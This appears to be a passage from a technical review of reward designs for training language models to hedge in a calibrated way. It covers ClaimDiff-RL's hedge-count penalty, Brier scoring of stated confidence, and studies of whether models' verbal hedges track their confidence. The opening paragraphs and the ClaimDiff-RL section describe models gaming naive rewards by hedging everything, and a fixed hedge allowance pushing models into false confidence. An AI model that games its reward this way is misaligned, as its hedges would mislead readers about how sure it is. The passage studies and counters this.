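An evaluator that drops the hedge scores a claim the same with or without it. The word "probably" therefore gets no credit on average, and a model that hedges exactly when it should scores no higher than one that never hedges. Under the other two treatments, hedging a false claim raises the score from 0.75 to 1 and hedging a true one does not lower precision, so a model trained on such a reward would do best to hedge everything.

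Marking individual tokens doesn't solve the problem. If "probably" is one of BALTO's neutral tokens, it gets a weight of zero whether the date is right or wrong, and the wrong date, "1910," gets −1 with or without the hedge. Training may teach the model to avoid the date but not to express doubt about it. Among the token-level methods, RLFH is an exception because its labels distinguish hedged claims from unhedged ones.

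### Penalizing too many hedges

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward with two defenses against hedging everything. It trains a model to write long image captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks them against the image. The judge counts a phrase such as "A or B" as an error if the image clearly shows which is right. After combining the judge's findings into a reward R, the method also multiplies R by

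$$\exp\!\big(-c \cdot \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big).$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases in the caption, such as "possibly" or "might be", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, which depends on the caption's length. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. If c were 0.1, each excess hedge would multiply the reward by about 0.905, and five would multiply it by about 0.607.

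The judge assesses whether a hedge was justified, while the formula only counts phrases, so beyond a fixed allowance it penalizes a justified hedge as much as an evasive one. This is tolerable for captions because the model is given the image and seldom needs to be unsure. A model that writes biographies from memory has much better reasons to be unsure, and a fixed allowance would push it toward false confidence about obscure people.

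### Scoring the stated confidence

A more principled approach treats a hedge as a probability and scores it against the facts. If q is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the Brier score is

$$(q - y)^2,$$

where lower is better. A model that is right with probability p gets the lowest average by stating q = p, so it gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence or its doubt. The table assigns a probability to each wording purely for illustration.

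| Wording | Stated probability | Score if true | Score if false | Average if 30% likely | Average if 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in 1910" | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "probably in 1910" | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| "possibly in 1910" | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The doubtful date scores highest with "possibly" and the well-known one with no hedge, so hedging everything is no longer the best strategy. A developer could compute this score for each claim and assign it to the tokens of both the claim and its hedge. The hedge often comes first, as in "She probably won", so the model has to estimate its chance of being right before it writes the date.

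The reward needs a term for correct claims as well as one for calibration because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers incorrectly and states 0 percent confidence has no calibration error. Stating confidence as a number makes scoring easier but can sound absurd. In their 2025 preprint, they imagine a model saying it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

None of the rewards for long answers described so far applies such a score to each claim, though RLFH's labels for hedged claims come closest. An alternative is to judge hedges by their effect on readers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes an earlier definition that counts a long answer as calibrated if its statements of confidence let people make calibrated predictions. Using this definition means judging the whole answer instead of each claim, and it avoids having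 to decide what "probably" means in isolation.

### Do hedges match a model's confidence?

A table that assigns probabilities to words such as "probably" is reliable only if a model uses each word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models do this on 11 sets of questions. They allowed the models to use "probably" differently from people, as long as each model used it consistently.

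The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and measuring the share that didn't contradict it. They averaged this share over all sentences containing "probably" to find how much confidence the word expresses for that model on that task. This method measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a model that had learned the wrong year for an event would repeat it every time and count as certain.

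On new questions from the same task, these averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, and on other tasks by 0.12 to 0.29. Different hedges also had similar averages. Within a task, the standard deviation between them was only 8 to 29 percent of their mean, even though the models' confidence in single sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. A reader who sees "possibly" instead of "probably" therefore learns little about how sure the model is.

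Most of the consistency in how the models ranked hedges came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers, and with it included, the average correlation between the rankings on different tasks was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models within a family used hedges more stably, but they didn't distinguish between them any better. Telling a model that it had good insight into its own uncertainty made the hedges even less distinct.

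These results suggest that, unless they train the model further, developers should treat its hedging as a yes-or-no signal. The models had instructions to answer briefly and use at most one hedge per sentence, so the results might not hold for hedges in a long biography.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested models' choice of words separately from their ability to estimate their own confidence by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models lists of 100 predicted probabilities for events such as floods. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when stronger phrases go with higher numbers and lower when a model leaves phrases unused.

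GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases closely matched published expert definitions. The next best model scored 0.78. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Supplying summary statistics didn't help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

The low uncertainty scores may be too harsh. Even the most spread-out predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might never choose "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57. The likelihood result matters more for a claim such as "probably in 1910", and it shows that at least one model can turn a known probability into a suitable word. The experiment does not establish whether that model can find the right probability for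 its own claims, which is where the models in the SimpleQA experiment went wrong.
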